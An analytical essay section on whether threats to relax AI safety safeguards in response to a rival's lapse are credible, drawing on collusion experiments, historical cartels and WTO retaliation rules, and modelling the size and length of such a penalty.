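Cooper and Kühn designed a game for which the theory makes an unusually clear prediction. Two players meet for two periods and choose a Low, Medium or High price in each. The main payoffs to a player, in the experiment's own currency, are:

| | Both Low | Both Medium | Both High | Choosing Medium against the other's High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
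| **Period 1** | 15 | 45 | 60 | 114 |
| **Period 2** | 30 | 90 | 120 | 96 |

In the first period, a player gains 54 by undercutting a partner who chose High. In the second, a player who expects the other to choose Low, Medium or High does best by choosing the same. The players can therefore deter cheating by planning to choose High in the second period if both complied and Low if anyone cheated. Compared with High, Low reduces a cheater's payoff by 90, while Medium reduces it by only 30, less than the gain from cheating. But Low also reduces the cheated player's payoff by 90. If the players can talk between the periods, they would agree on High whatever had happened, so the plan should fail, as in the two-round example in Ray's lecture notes. The players cannot punish only the cheater, because the game has no second-period equilibrium that favours the cheated player.

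The experiment had 346 participants, recruited from the undergraduates of Case Western Reserve University, in five groups of 64 to 76. Each played up to 20 rounds of the two-period game, with a new partner each time. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4% chose High in the first period. From the eleventh round, the groups had different ways of communicating:

| Communication from round 11 | High prices in the first period |
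|---|---|
| None | Died out |
| Set messages about first-period prices | Rose, then almost disappeared |
| Set messages that could include a plan for the second period | Rose, then fell to 12% |
| Free chat before the first period | Rose, fell until round 17, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before each period | Rose and stayed high |

Only the last group could renegotiate, and it cooperated the most. The difference from the group that could chat only beforehand was statistically significant at the 1% level.

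The players in the last group did renegotiate and forgive cheating, much as the theory predicts. When one of them had broken an agreement, somebody suggested High for the second period in 89% of the conversations, and in 64% of the pairs that discussed it, both players chose High. Cheated players chose High in 65% of cases, compared with 45% in the group that could chat only beforehand. The gap widened to 75% against 39% in rounds 16 to 20. Most players did not cheat, even though cheating was profitable, as the theory predicted. Cheating raised a player's total by an average of 10 units in the first two rounds with chat and 35 units in rounds 15 and 16.

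Cooper and Kühn attribute this to reproach. In 73% of cases, the cheated player told the cheater off, often in language that the instructions had forbidden. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". About half the cheaters apologised. A reproach works rather like a one-sided penalty. It hurts only the recipient, if it hurts anyone, so the injured player has no reason to give it up.

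The evidence that reproach deters people from breaking agreements is indirect. Of the 76 players in this group, 56 were never reproached, and they broke only 2% of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49%, and their rate rose slightly, to 52%, after a first reproach, so being reproached did not reform them. Fear of reproach may have kept the 56 honest, but the comparison is partly circular, since people who never cheat give nobody a reason to reproach them.

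Executives may also care less than students about harsh words. As Cooper and Kühn point out, executives may feel more loyal to their colleagues than to a rival's staff, and may regard a broken agreement as part of the game, as poker players regard a bluff. The stakes were also tiny, with a gain of 35 units worth about 27 cents. A company that stood to gain billions of dollars might put up with a lot of reproach.

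When players could chat only before the first period, receiving an explicit threat to choose Low reduced the probability of cheating by about 26 percentage points. Players who could send only preset messages made threats more often, but 90% of their threats were to choose Medium, which was too mild to make cheating unprofitable. Those who received such a threat cheated as often as everyone else.

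### Set messages, costly messages and larger groups

*Credible Communication and Cooperation* (Andersson and Wengström, 2012) reports a result closer to what the theory predicts. It also used a two-stage game, and compared players who could communicate only beforehand with players who could communicate again between the stages. Messages sent before play increased cooperation when players had no second chance to talk, and the effect was significantly smaller when they had one. In the 2011 version of the paper, the early messages had a significant effect only when there were no later ones. Players seem to have given less weight to what others told them at the start if those others could revise it later.

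Cooper and Kühn think the two experiments had different results because Andersson and Wengström's players could send only a limited set of messages and so could not reproach each other. They tested this by letting some of their own players send a set message about the second period after seeing the result of the first. This neither increased nor decreased cooperation. On their account, talking after a breach lets the players cancel a punishment that would also hurt the injured player, but it also lets the injured player punish the other with a reproach, at little or no loss. If they are right, AI developers whose leaders know each other and speak freely can do both, whereas companies that communicate through standard reports to an auditor might only be able to cancel the punishment.

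The best laboratory support for McCutcheon's argument that antitrust law can help a cartel comes from an earlier experiment by Andersson and Wengström. Pairs of players acted as firms and competed on price over repeated periods. Messages were free in one treatment, cheap in another and expensive in a third. When messages cost more, the players sent fewer, set significantly higher prices and kept to their agreements better. In the working-paper version, Andersson and Wengström conclude that the results support McCutcheon's prediction.

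It is less certain that costly renegotiation was the reason. The charge applied to all messages, including those that set up an agreement, and a player who pays to propose a high price may seem more serious than one who proposes it for free. The theory also may not predict that free messages would do any harm in this experiment. Prices in a laboratory usually move in fixed steps, and Andersson and Wengström found that the weak test is too permissive to matter in that case.

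Free talk can also help larger groups. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared price-setting markets of two, four, six and eight firms, with and without communication. Talking raised profits at every size, though the gain did not steadily grow or shrink with the number of firms. The comparison does not separate talk that sets up an agreement from talk that forgives a breach.

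Barrett's treaty theory predicts that more players will cooperate when cooperation costs more, and that the number who cooperate will not depend on the size of the group. *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* reports an experiment that followed the model's assumptions closely and found "very little support" for either prediction. This is a reason not to use Barrett's limits to estimate how many AI developers could restrain one another. It is weaker evidence against Farrell and Maskin's test, which differs from Barrett's.

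In all these games except perhaps the last, a player who looked could tell whether the other had cheated. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) varied what players learned about each other's past actions. Some had perfect information, some saw a noisy signal shared by both players, and some saw a private noisy signal. Players sustained cooperation in all three conditions, but with noisy signals they used more complex and more lenient strategies. So if a developer doesn't respond to a rival's apparent lapse, the reason might be doubt about the evidence rather than forgiveness.

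### The sugar refiners' weekly meetings

Cartels provide evidence about companies with real money at stake. In December 1927, fourteen firms that owned nearly all US cane sugar refining capacity founded the Sugar Institute. They agreed on rules that made secret price cuts easier to detect, such as publicly announced prices and a ban on quantity discounts, but did not fix prices directly. Louis Placé, vice president of a mid-size refinery in Philadelphia, regularly attended the meetings and wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes for a handful of colleagues between January 1929 and mid-1930.

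The refiners met every week, so they had regular chances to cancel a punishment. Their collusion still had some success. The gap between the price of refined sugar and the cost of the raw sugar in it rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds compared with the previous three years. The refiners' profit margin as a share of the price more than doubled, reaching about three-quarters of its level in 1892, when a single company had 92% of the market.

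The refiners were lenient with isolated cheating. When the Institute's investigators uncovered a secret discount, the refiner typically confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, and then stopped, and the others took no further action. If a refiner cheated openly or for a long time, the others usually only matched what it had done. For example, when one firm lowered its charge for rail shipments to the cheaper rate for barges, its rivals lowered their rail charges to the same level but did not retaliate by cutting the price of sugar. Refiners threatened to abandon the whole code only in the South, where many rules were being broken at once. The refiner C&H threatened to ask for the code's suspension in Texas so that everyone could "fight fire with fire".

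The refiners usually answered in kind, and OpenAI's clause is similarly limited to the capability area concerned. The refiners also expected a firm to tell the others before it departed from the rules. When Savannah, a refiner in the Southeast, complained of competition from the Cuban refiner Hershey, the Institute allowed its members to respond in kind as long as they named the competitor and the territory. But when Godchaux, another member, stopped the Institute from auditing its stocks until a rival ended a forbidden practice, the others objected. According to Placé, they held that Godchaux could meet the competition only if it did so openly.

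The meetings also prevented mistaken punishments. In March 1929, the refiner American accused Federal of giving customers a hidden discount by loading their barges without charge, and the two argued over whether "free on board" included loading. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale, but Placé examined it and decided it was only part of the accused firm's bookkeeping. If the refiners had made it hard to meet in order to protect their threats, they would have had fewer chances to discover such errors.

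Placé recorded no case in which a refiner withdrew a threat or bargained its way out of a punishment for cheating, and no suggestion that the members should meet less often. This could mean that renegotiation was not a problem for them, but it could also mean that the refiners expected to renegotiate and so avoided making any threat they would later want to cancel. The second possibility would also help to explain why their punishments were so mild.

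Copying a cheat also may not have been a punishment. A refiner that lowered its rail charges after a rival had done so kept customers it might otherwise have lost, so it could have acted purely for its own benefit, as a developer in the base model does when it relaxes its safeguards after its rival already has.

The refiners had a practical reason to avoid switching repeatedly between restraint and retaliation. They sold through brokers who earned a commission on every sale and so gained by breaking the code. The refiners would have struggled to get these brokers to follow the code one week, ignore it the next and then return to it. One refiner did not trust its own sales staff to enforce its contracts, so it gave that job to a separate department. An AI developer might meet similar resistance from its product teams if it tried to restore safeguards after a period of faster releases.

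### Cartels that made firms pay for overselling

The sugar refiners had no easy way to compensate a member that had lost sales. At one meeting they agreed that Colonial, whose sales had dropped sharply, needed a way to catch up, but there is no record that they provided one. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes the standard method that later cartels used to compensate such members.

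In the early 1990s, the five main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, set a sales quota for each company. A manager at Ajinomoto, one of the five, collected their sales reports and prepared a monthly scorecard. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995 had the same rule and used independent Swiss auditors to check the reported sales. At a meeting in November 1991, its members determined that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), and the purchase apparently went ahead. The members' production stayed very close to plan.

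An earlier example is the International Steel Agreement of 1926. A country that exceeded its quota paid $4 into a common fund for each excess ton, and a country that fell short received $2 for each missing ton. Harrington and Skrzypacz also list transfer schemes in the cartels for vitamins, choline chloride and several other chemicals.

Of the field evidence, these payments come closest to a one-sided penalty. ADM gained from the citric acid purchase and so had no reason to agree to cancel it. The cartel could also punish a member without interrupting its collusion, just as AI developers could keep their safeguards in place if the lapsed developer paid compensation.

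Much as the theory predicts, the firms that owed payments could not expect the others to waive them, so some tried to hide what they had sold. Cheil, a member of the lysine cartel, told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, which kept the scorecard, concealed 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and one internal memo read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business". A developer could probably hide a lapse in its safeguards more easily, because safeguards are much harder to measure than sales.

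The payments may also depend on a harsher threat. In the simplest case Harrington and Skrzypacz consider, every firm knows the total demand, so the firms can tell that somebody has lied if the reported sales do not add up to it. They cannot tell who lied, and they keep one another honest by threatening to punish everyone. If that punishment is a return to ordinary competition, they would all prefer to cancel it. A cartel could therefore use a one-sided penalty for overselling and still depend on a mutual punishment to make its members report truthfully.

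Firms in these markets could also exceed their quotas by chance, because nobody controls demand exactly. Buying from a competitor to make up for the excess may have seemed like settling a debt, which is easier to accept than a penalty for bad faith. Researchers know most about cartels that the authorities caught. Cooper and Kühn note that these cartels were successful enough to be worth prosecuting, so studying them reveals little about how often similar arrangements failed.

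### People and language models in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, describes an experiment in which two players raced as AI developers. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Every Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, which applied only if that player won or tied. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

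Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reproduce the game and give its payoffs. Each player earns 1 in a round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If only one chooses Unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The player who is ahead at the end also wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tie. A setback wipes out everything the player has earned, including the prize.

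These figures show when the players would want to call off a race. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so each player can expect the following:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, both players do slightly better by racing, so a race would not punish anyone. At 60% and 90%, both would gain a great deal by returning to Safe. Participants still chose Unsafe often in all three treatments. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% treatments, a comparison they had planned in advance.

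They then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence is weaker for the effect that gave the paper its title. When both had just chosen Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

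A player who falls behind has a selfish reason to choose Unsafe. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other never does, the first finishes half a step ahead and competes alone for the whole prize. The other can catch up by choosing Unsafe once. The participants may therefore have only been trying to catch up, not to punish the other player or deter further Unsafe choices.

In the task as published, players only choose between Safe and Unsafe. They cannot send messages and have no separate way to punish each other. Players could return to Safe in any round, but to propose a truce they had to choose Safe and risk falling behind. They were more likely to switch to Safe if their rival had just chosen it, and they tended to stay with Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen it. This does not show that people would refuse to cancel a mutual punishment, since two players who both wanted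 to stop might have carried on because neither could tell the other.

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues put language models in the same race and extended it to as many as five players. Each model received the state of the race and the previous moves, then chose without seeing the others' choices for that round. The models could not negotiate with each other. The seven models had no common strategy. Some chose Unsafe about equally often overall but responded differently to risk, to their rivals' moves and to their position in the race. Unsafe choices did not steadily rise or fall as competitors were added.

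Before interpreting how the models played, Pham and colleagues asked them 41 questions to test whether they understood the game's rules, payoffs and current state. Models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoffs. Some also chose differently when the labels for the two actions changed but the game did not. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence of how a company would respond to a lapse, and no evidence about renegotiation.

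### How the four views fare

The view that threats are empty is right that people will forgive, at least when they can talk freely. Most of Cooper and Kühn's players waived a punishment that would have hurt them as well as the cheater, which made cheating profitable. But cooperation survived, so people who would forgive each other can sometimes still restrain each other. Something other than the threat of punishment has to discourage lapses, and it is uncertain whether reproach would be enough for companies in a race worth billions of dollars.

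Cartels provide the best support for the view that a threat is credible if the injured party gains from it, since several independently adopted payments to firms that had sold less than their quotas. But they support compensation more than relaxation, because none of them rewarded an injured member by letting it break the rules while the offender kept them. An experiment could compare a one-sided penalty with a mutual one among players free to cancel either, but none of the experiments here does.

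The evidence is divided on whether harsh threats survive because renegotiation is difficult. Costly messages made collusion more stable in one experiment, but free conversation helped it in another. The sugar refiners met every week and still colluded with some success. People don't seem afraid to propose forgiveness. In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, one player proposed it after nearly every breach, and the other usually accepted.

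The players in the AI race and the sugar refiners both copied a rival's lapse when it was in their own interest, as the fourth view expects. Players found it harder to restore restraint when they could not discuss it. Anyone designing a clause therefore faces a trade-off. If developers find it difficult to talk after a lapse, a threat of mutual relaxation is more credible, but they are also less likely to return to restraint.

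## How large a relaxation to threaten

A developer that wants its clause to deter rivals must also decide how far it would relax its safeguards. In the one-sided penalty, A drops all its safeguards for a period while B, which has lapsed, keeps all of its own. This is more than deterrence requires in the base model. Suppose A relaxes only to r, between 0 and 1. A then earns 2 + r in the penalty period and B earns 2 − 3r. If r is too small, B lapses anyway, and if r is too large, A may not want to carry out the threat. The limits on r calculated here illustrate the base model, whose payoffs are invented, and do not estimate what a real company should threaten.

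### The smallest penalty that deters

If B lapses fully, it gains 1 at once and loses 3r one period later. At δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 2.7r when B chooses, so B does not gain by lapsing if r is at least 1/(3 × 0.9), or about 0.37. At that size, B earns about 0.89 during the penalty instead of 2. A earns 2.37, so A still has a reason to refuse if B asks it to cancel the penalty.

The size of the relaxation A needs to threaten depends on how much damage A can do to B compared with what B gains by lapsing. In the base model the ratio is three to one. At ten to one, A would need to relax only to 0.11. At 1.5 to one, it would need to relax to 0.74, and at one to one even a full relaxation for one period would not be enough.

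B must also be willing to serve the penalty. Farrell and Maskin set two bounds on an offender's average payoff from the start of its punishment. It must be low enough that one period at the offender's highest possible payoff is not worth the punishment, but higher than what the offender would earn by cheating during the punishment. In the base model, B's average must be below about 1.89 and above 3 − 3r, which is possible only if r is more than 0.37. For a one-period penalty, the same size both deters a lapse and makes B serve its punishment.

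Under a partial penalty, unlike a full one, A is tempted to relax further than the plan allows. When A is supposed to relax to 0.37, it could gain another 0.63 by dropping all its safeguards. The plan therefore has to treat the excess as a lapse and penalize A for it. A would lose 1 from that penalty after discounting, so it does better to stop at 0.37, provided B can see how far A has relaxed.

A can also scale its response to the size of B's lapse. If B relaxes only to 0.5, it gains 0.5, and A needs to relax only to about 0.19 for a period. This proportional rule would limit the damage when B's lapse is small or when the two disagree about whether it was a lapse.

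### Longer penalties and hidden lapses

A cannot relax less by doing so for longer. Five periods at about 0.09 would harm B enough in total to outweigh the gain from a lapse, but B would not serve such a penalty. If B drops its safeguards again in the first of the five periods, it gains 1 immediately and the penalty starts over in the next period. This adds only one period to B's penalty, five periods away, where a loss counts for only 0.59 of its size. To make B serve the penalty, 3r × 0.59 must be at least 1, so r must be at least 0.56.

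The minimum keeps rising with length, from 0.41 for two periods to 0.96 for ten. Starting gently and becoming harsher later does not help either, because under any schedule A has to relax to at least 0.37 in the first period to stop B from lapsing again.

A longer penalty helps when A might miss a lapse. Suppose A detects only half of B's lapses. B then expects to lose only half as much by lapsing, so a one-period penalty has to be twice as large, at 0.74. Adding a second period raises the expected loss without raising r. The table gives the smallest r for each purpose, assuming also that A watches B closely enough during a penalty to see any new lapse.

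| Length of the penalty | To make B serve it | To deter a lapse that A detects half the time | To do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 periods | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 3 periods | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 5 periods | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

A two-period penalty is best here. When the penalty lasts one period, the difficulty is deterring lapses that A might not notice, and a longer penalty helps by making up for those that go unpunished. Once it lasts two periods or more, the difficulty is getting B to serve it, and lengthening it further only makes that harder.

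The two-period penalty involves slightly more relaxation in total, 0.82 compared with 0.74, but has a much lower peak. If the danger to the public rises with the square of the relaxation, two periods at 0.41 do about 40% less harm than one at 0.74.

The advantage disappears if A is as likely to miss a lapse during the penalty as before it. A two-period penalty then needs an r of about 0.82, because B can lapse again during the penalty and might not be caught, so one period at 0.74 is better. A can therefore rely on a longer and milder penalty only if someone inspects B while it lasts, which an evaluator working inside B could do. If the evaluator were there from the start and caught every lapse, one period at 0.37 would be enough.

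Late detection is harder to make up for than uncertain detection. If A learns of the lapse one period late, B collects its gain of 1 twice before the penalty begins, and a one-period penalty must be at least 0.78. If A learns of it two periods late, no one-period penalty is large enough, but a penalty of 0.65 lasting two periods would be. A lapse during development, which outsiders may discover only when the model comes out, therefore calls for either a larger relaxation or an evaluator who can report it sooner.

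### The largest penalty a developer would carry out

In the base model, A's payoff keeps rising as it relaxes, so A would be willing to carry out any penalty up to a complete relaxation. This is unrealistic, because a company with no safeguards is exposed to its own accidents as well as its rival's. Suppose instead that the gain from relaxing to x is x − kx² rather than x. The first term is the cost and delay the developer saves. The second is the added danger to itself, which is slight at first and then grows faster than the savings. A larger k means the developer has more to lose from its own accidents.

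Fudenberg and Koh's model contains something similar, since a disaster ends the profits of the firm that caused it. In their example with steadily rising risk, a firm that races for a time t while its rival paces multiplies its profit, weighted by its chance of having survived so far, by e^(t − 1.6t²) compared with pacing. The exponent has the same form as x − kx², with k at about 1.6, but this is only a resemblance, because t measures how long the firm races and x measures how far a developer relaxes its safeguards.

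A penalty of size r leaves A no worse off than restraint only if r − kr² is at least 0, so r can be at most 1/k. With k = 2, the limit is 0.5. Above the limit, both A and B would be worse off during the penalty than under restraint, so they would agree to cancel it.

The same danger makes a lapse less tempting to B. When k = 2, B does best to relax to 0.25, which gains it only 0.125, and a full lapse would leave it worse off. A can outweigh that gain by threatening an r of only 0.125/2.7, or about 0.05. Every r between about 0.05 and 0.5 therefore deters B and leaves A no worse off than under restraint.

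| k, the same for both developers | B's most profitable lapse | Smallest r that deters it | Largest r that A would carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

For any k of 1 or more, the upper limit is about eleven times the lower one, so two similar developers would have a lot of room for error even if they knew k only roughly. With k = 2, a threat of 0.15 would still work if B's temptation turned out to be three times as large as expected, or if A's own k were actually 6.

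If even a slight relaxation is never worthwhile, as is probably true of security for model weights, the range disappears and A has no credible threat, but it doesn't need one either.

Threats in the upper part of the range are risky because the developers might renegotiate them. With k = 2, A gains most from a penalty when r is 0.25. If the plan calls for more than that, both developers would prefer a milder penalty, because A would gain more and B would lose less. The weak test does not catch this, because the milder penalty is not part of the plan. A reduction from 0.4 to 0.25 would still leave a penalty large enough to deter B. But if the plan calls for 0.48, A would gain only about 0.02 from carrying it out, and would gain just as much by relaxing to 0.02, which is too little to deter anyone. If B bargains hard, the harsher threat could therefore end in a penalty that is too mild to work.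 Below 0.25, A loses by agreeing to any reduction, so it has a reason to refuse.

Deterrence is harder when developers differ in how much they have to lose. Suppose B ignores the danger to itself and gains 1 from a full lapse, as in the base model, while A is careful. A has to relax to at least 0.37 to deter B, but will not go above 1/k. A can meet both conditions only if its k is at most 2.7, and a longer penalty does not help because its first period would still have to reach 0.37. Even at k = 2, where A would accept anything up to 0.5, both developers would rather settle on 0.25, which is too small to deter B. To rule out such a settlement as well, A's k has to be no more than about 1.35. A careful company can therefore threaten another careful company with a small relaxation, but it may have no credible threat that would restrain a reckless one.

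### Harm to outsiders and false alarms

The argument for a small r depends on the chance that A will carry out the penalty, either because B misjudges A or because A wrongly concludes that B has lapsed. Without that chance, A would never have to carry out the threat, so the threat would not harm the public whatever its size, and A might as well choose the largest credible r.

Suppose that in every period of restraint, each developer faces a 5% chance of a false accusation, which leads to a one-period penalty. In the base model, the smallest r that deters a lapse rises from 0.37 to about 0.40, because B sometimes suffers the penalty even when it complies and so has a little less to lose by lapsing. About one period in eleven will be a penalty period. Out of the 4 per period that the two developers would otherwise earn together, they lose an average of 0.07 at r = 0.4 and 0.18 at r = 1. The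 public's exposure is two and a half times as large at r = 1 as at r = 0.4, or about six times as large if the harm rises with the square of the relaxation.

A smaller r also gives A less reason to accuse B falsely. In the base model, a successful false accusation is worth 1 to A if the penalty is a full relaxation and 0.37 if the penalty is the smallest relaxation that deters.

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took losses to society into account. In the model with k, a developer that cared about the public would have a higher k. It would be less tempted to lapse but also less willing to carry out a large penalty, so both limits on r would fall.

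This points to the smallest r that deters, plus a margin for error whose size depends on which mistake is worse. If r is slightly too small, the threat fails completely and the public may face a full lapse, whereas a slightly larger r than necessary makes each false alarm a little more damaging. A designer who is unsure about the lower limit should therefore set r above their estimate of it.

### Harm as the measure in trade law

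Governments have dealt with a similar question in trade agreements. When one country breaks its commitments, another may raise its own tariffs in response, which hurts consumers and exporters on both sides. Under Article 22.4 of its Dispute Settlement Understanding, the World Trade Organization can authorise only retaliation "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the harm the injured country has suffered.

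In the base model, a full lapse by B harms A by 3. A would do the same harm to B by relaxing fully for one period, so a rule of equivalence would permit any r up to 1, which is 2.7 times the smallest r that deters. The two differ because the WTO's rule depends on the victim's loss, whereas deterrence depends on the offender's gain, and in the base model a lapse harms the victim three times as much as it benefits the offender. With k = 2, B's best lapse is to 0.25, and equivalence would permit any r up to 0.25. An r of 0.25 is well above the lower limit of 0.05 and is also the penalty from which A gains most.

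However, equivalence is not always enough to deter B. In the base model, if A detects only a third of full lapses, a one-period penalty would need an r of 1.11, which is more than a rule of equivalence would permit and more than A could carry out.

If the offending country objects to the proposed level of retaliation, a WTO arbitrator decides whether it is equivalent to the harm, normally within 60 days of the deadline for complying. The injured country may not retaliate in the meantime. Developers would need a similar procedure if they threatened partial relaxations, since A gains by going further than the plan allows.

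WTO retaliation is timed very differently from a one-sided penalty. It begins only after the offending country has had time to comply, and it lasts only until the country removes the measure or the dispute otherwise ends. As a general rule, a panel's report is due within nine months, or twelve with an appeal, and the guideline for arbitrators allows up to fifteen months more. A country that used all this time and then complied could break the rules for about two years without facing retaliation, so the system gives countries much less reason to avoid a breach than to end one. In the base model, a developer with the same opportunity would lapse, then restore its safeguards just before the deadline.

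Legal scholars disagree about what the retaliation is for. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that in WTO rulings its general purpose is to induce the offender to comply, but that restoring the balance between the parties carries more weight in setting its level. Spamann, in *The Myth of ‘Rebalancing’ Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, disputes the common assumption that retaliation restores any such balance. Economists come closer to treating it as deterrence. Bown and Reynolds (2017) model trade disputes as a response to governments that use import protection to shift part of its cost onto their trading partners. Retaliation that only cancelled the benefit of shifting this cost would correspond to the lower limit on r.

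Beshkar (2010), in *Optimal remedies in international trade agreements*, argues for retaliation smaller than the breach. In this model, a government sometimes comes under strong pressure from an industry to restrict imports, and only that government knows how strong the pressure is. The best agreement lets it raise its tariff at such times and lets its partner raise one in return, but by less. Retaliation reduces the two governments' joint welfare, so the agreement should use only as much as is needed to stop governments from exaggerating the pressure they are under.

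The same reasoning supports a small r for developers, since a relaxation by A destroys more value than it creates. But Beshkar also wants governments to break their commitments when they gain more than their partners lose. That is harder to accept for safeguards, because much of the harm from a lapse falls on people outside the two companies, whose losses aren't counted.

Beshkar concludes that if only equal retaliation is practical, the WTO should authorise it at random, with a probability below one. In the base model, a 37% chance of a full relaxation would deter B as well as a guaranteed relaxation to 0.37. A random threat is worse for developers that endanger themselves by relaxing. With k = 2, a full relaxation would leave A worse off by 1 instead of better off, so A would refuse to carry it out if the draw required it.

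*Punishment and Dispute Settlement in Trade Agreements* finds that the best trade agreement will usually include punishments at least roughly commensurate with the violation. It treats trade agreements as incomplete contracts, which cannot foresee every case. Clauses about safeguards are incomplete too, because nobody can list in advance every way to weaken them. But matching the size of the violation is a poorer guide if A's relaxation endangers people who had no part in the breach.

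Harm to outsiders is a reason to deter lapses, but it is a poor measure of how far A should relax in response. Grossman and Sykes, in *'Optimal' Retaliation in the WTO*, ask what "equivalent" can mean economically, and whether retaliation should reflect only the complaining country's losses or those of other countries as well. If an AI clause counted the danger that B's lapse created for the public, A could relax further and expose the same public to more danger. With three or more developers, a developer uninvolved in the dispute would be harmed in the same way.

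Ludema (2001), in *Optimal international trade agreements and dispute settlement procedures*, studied renegotiation-proof equilibria in trade agreements, in order to understand, according to Bown (2002), how they affect the longer-term goal of lower tariffs. Klimenko, Ramey and Watson (2008), in *Recurrent trade agreements and the value of external enforcement*, found that countries that negotiate continually cannot sustain cooperation without an outside institution. Even without coercive power, an institution can restore the incentive to cooperate by delaying the resolution of disputes or imposing direct penalties. Their result suggests that choosing the right r may not be enough if developers can reopen the terms at any time and no outside body helps enforce them.

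### The limit in OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a different limit. The table compares this limit with the others for the most profitable lapse in each version of the model.

| Rule for A's relaxation r | Base model (B lapses to 1) | k = 2 (B lapses to 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Large enough to deter in one period | At least 0.37 | At least 0.05 |
| Equivalent to the harm A suffered | At most 1 | At most 0.25 |
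| Small enough that A would carry it out | At most 1 | At most 0.5 |
| More protective than B, while B is still relaxed | Below 1 | Below 0.25 |
| More protective than B, once B has restored its safeguards | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's limit would leave enough room for an effective penalty if only the size of the relaxation mattered. A relaxation to 0.37 is much smaller than a full lapse, and one to 0.05 is much smaller than a lapse to 0.25. But timing is still the obstacle, as the last row shows.

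Comparing OpenAI's safeguards with those the rival had during its lapse would remove this obstacle. OpenAI could then relax its own safeguards for a limited time after the rival had restored its safeguards, and still be more protective than the rival had been. But OpenAI has also promised that an adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Once the rival has restored its safeguards, any relaxation large enough to hurt the rival by increasing danger would probably break that promise. A relaxation that hurt the rival mainly through competition, such as a slightly earlier release, might not break it.

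### What a developer would need to measure

To set r for real safeguards, a developer would need at least five quantities for which there appear to be no published estimates:

- how much a rival gains by lapsing, compared with how much it would lose if others relaxed
- how quickly the danger to a developer rises as it relaxes its own safeguards (k in the model)
- how likely others are to detect a lapse, and how soon
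- how often they would see a lapse that had not happened
- how much harm each degree of relaxation would do to the public

The closest thing to a measurement is OpenAI's estimate of the extra computing power its monitoring needs. But that estimate does not measure how much profit or time OpenAI would gain by switching the monitoring off, let alone how much a rival would lose. Companies could learn more from their own delays. A developer that postpones a release by six weeks could compare its sales and its customers' choices before and after the delay to estimate roughly what the delay cost and how much its competitors gained.

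Another problem is that the scale from 0 to 1 treats all safeguards as interchangeable. The scale has a fairly clear meaning for testing time. If a developer normally tests a model for ten weeks, a relaxation of 0.37 would mean testing it for a little over six, assuming each week contributes about equally. Its meaning for a misuse filter is much less clear. Blocking 37% fewer dangerous requests could make almost no difference if the filter still stopped every serious attacker, or it could remove nearly all the protection if attackers could try again. Testing time and release dates are therefore better suited to a graduated threat than filters are, and easier for a rival to check, at least after the release.
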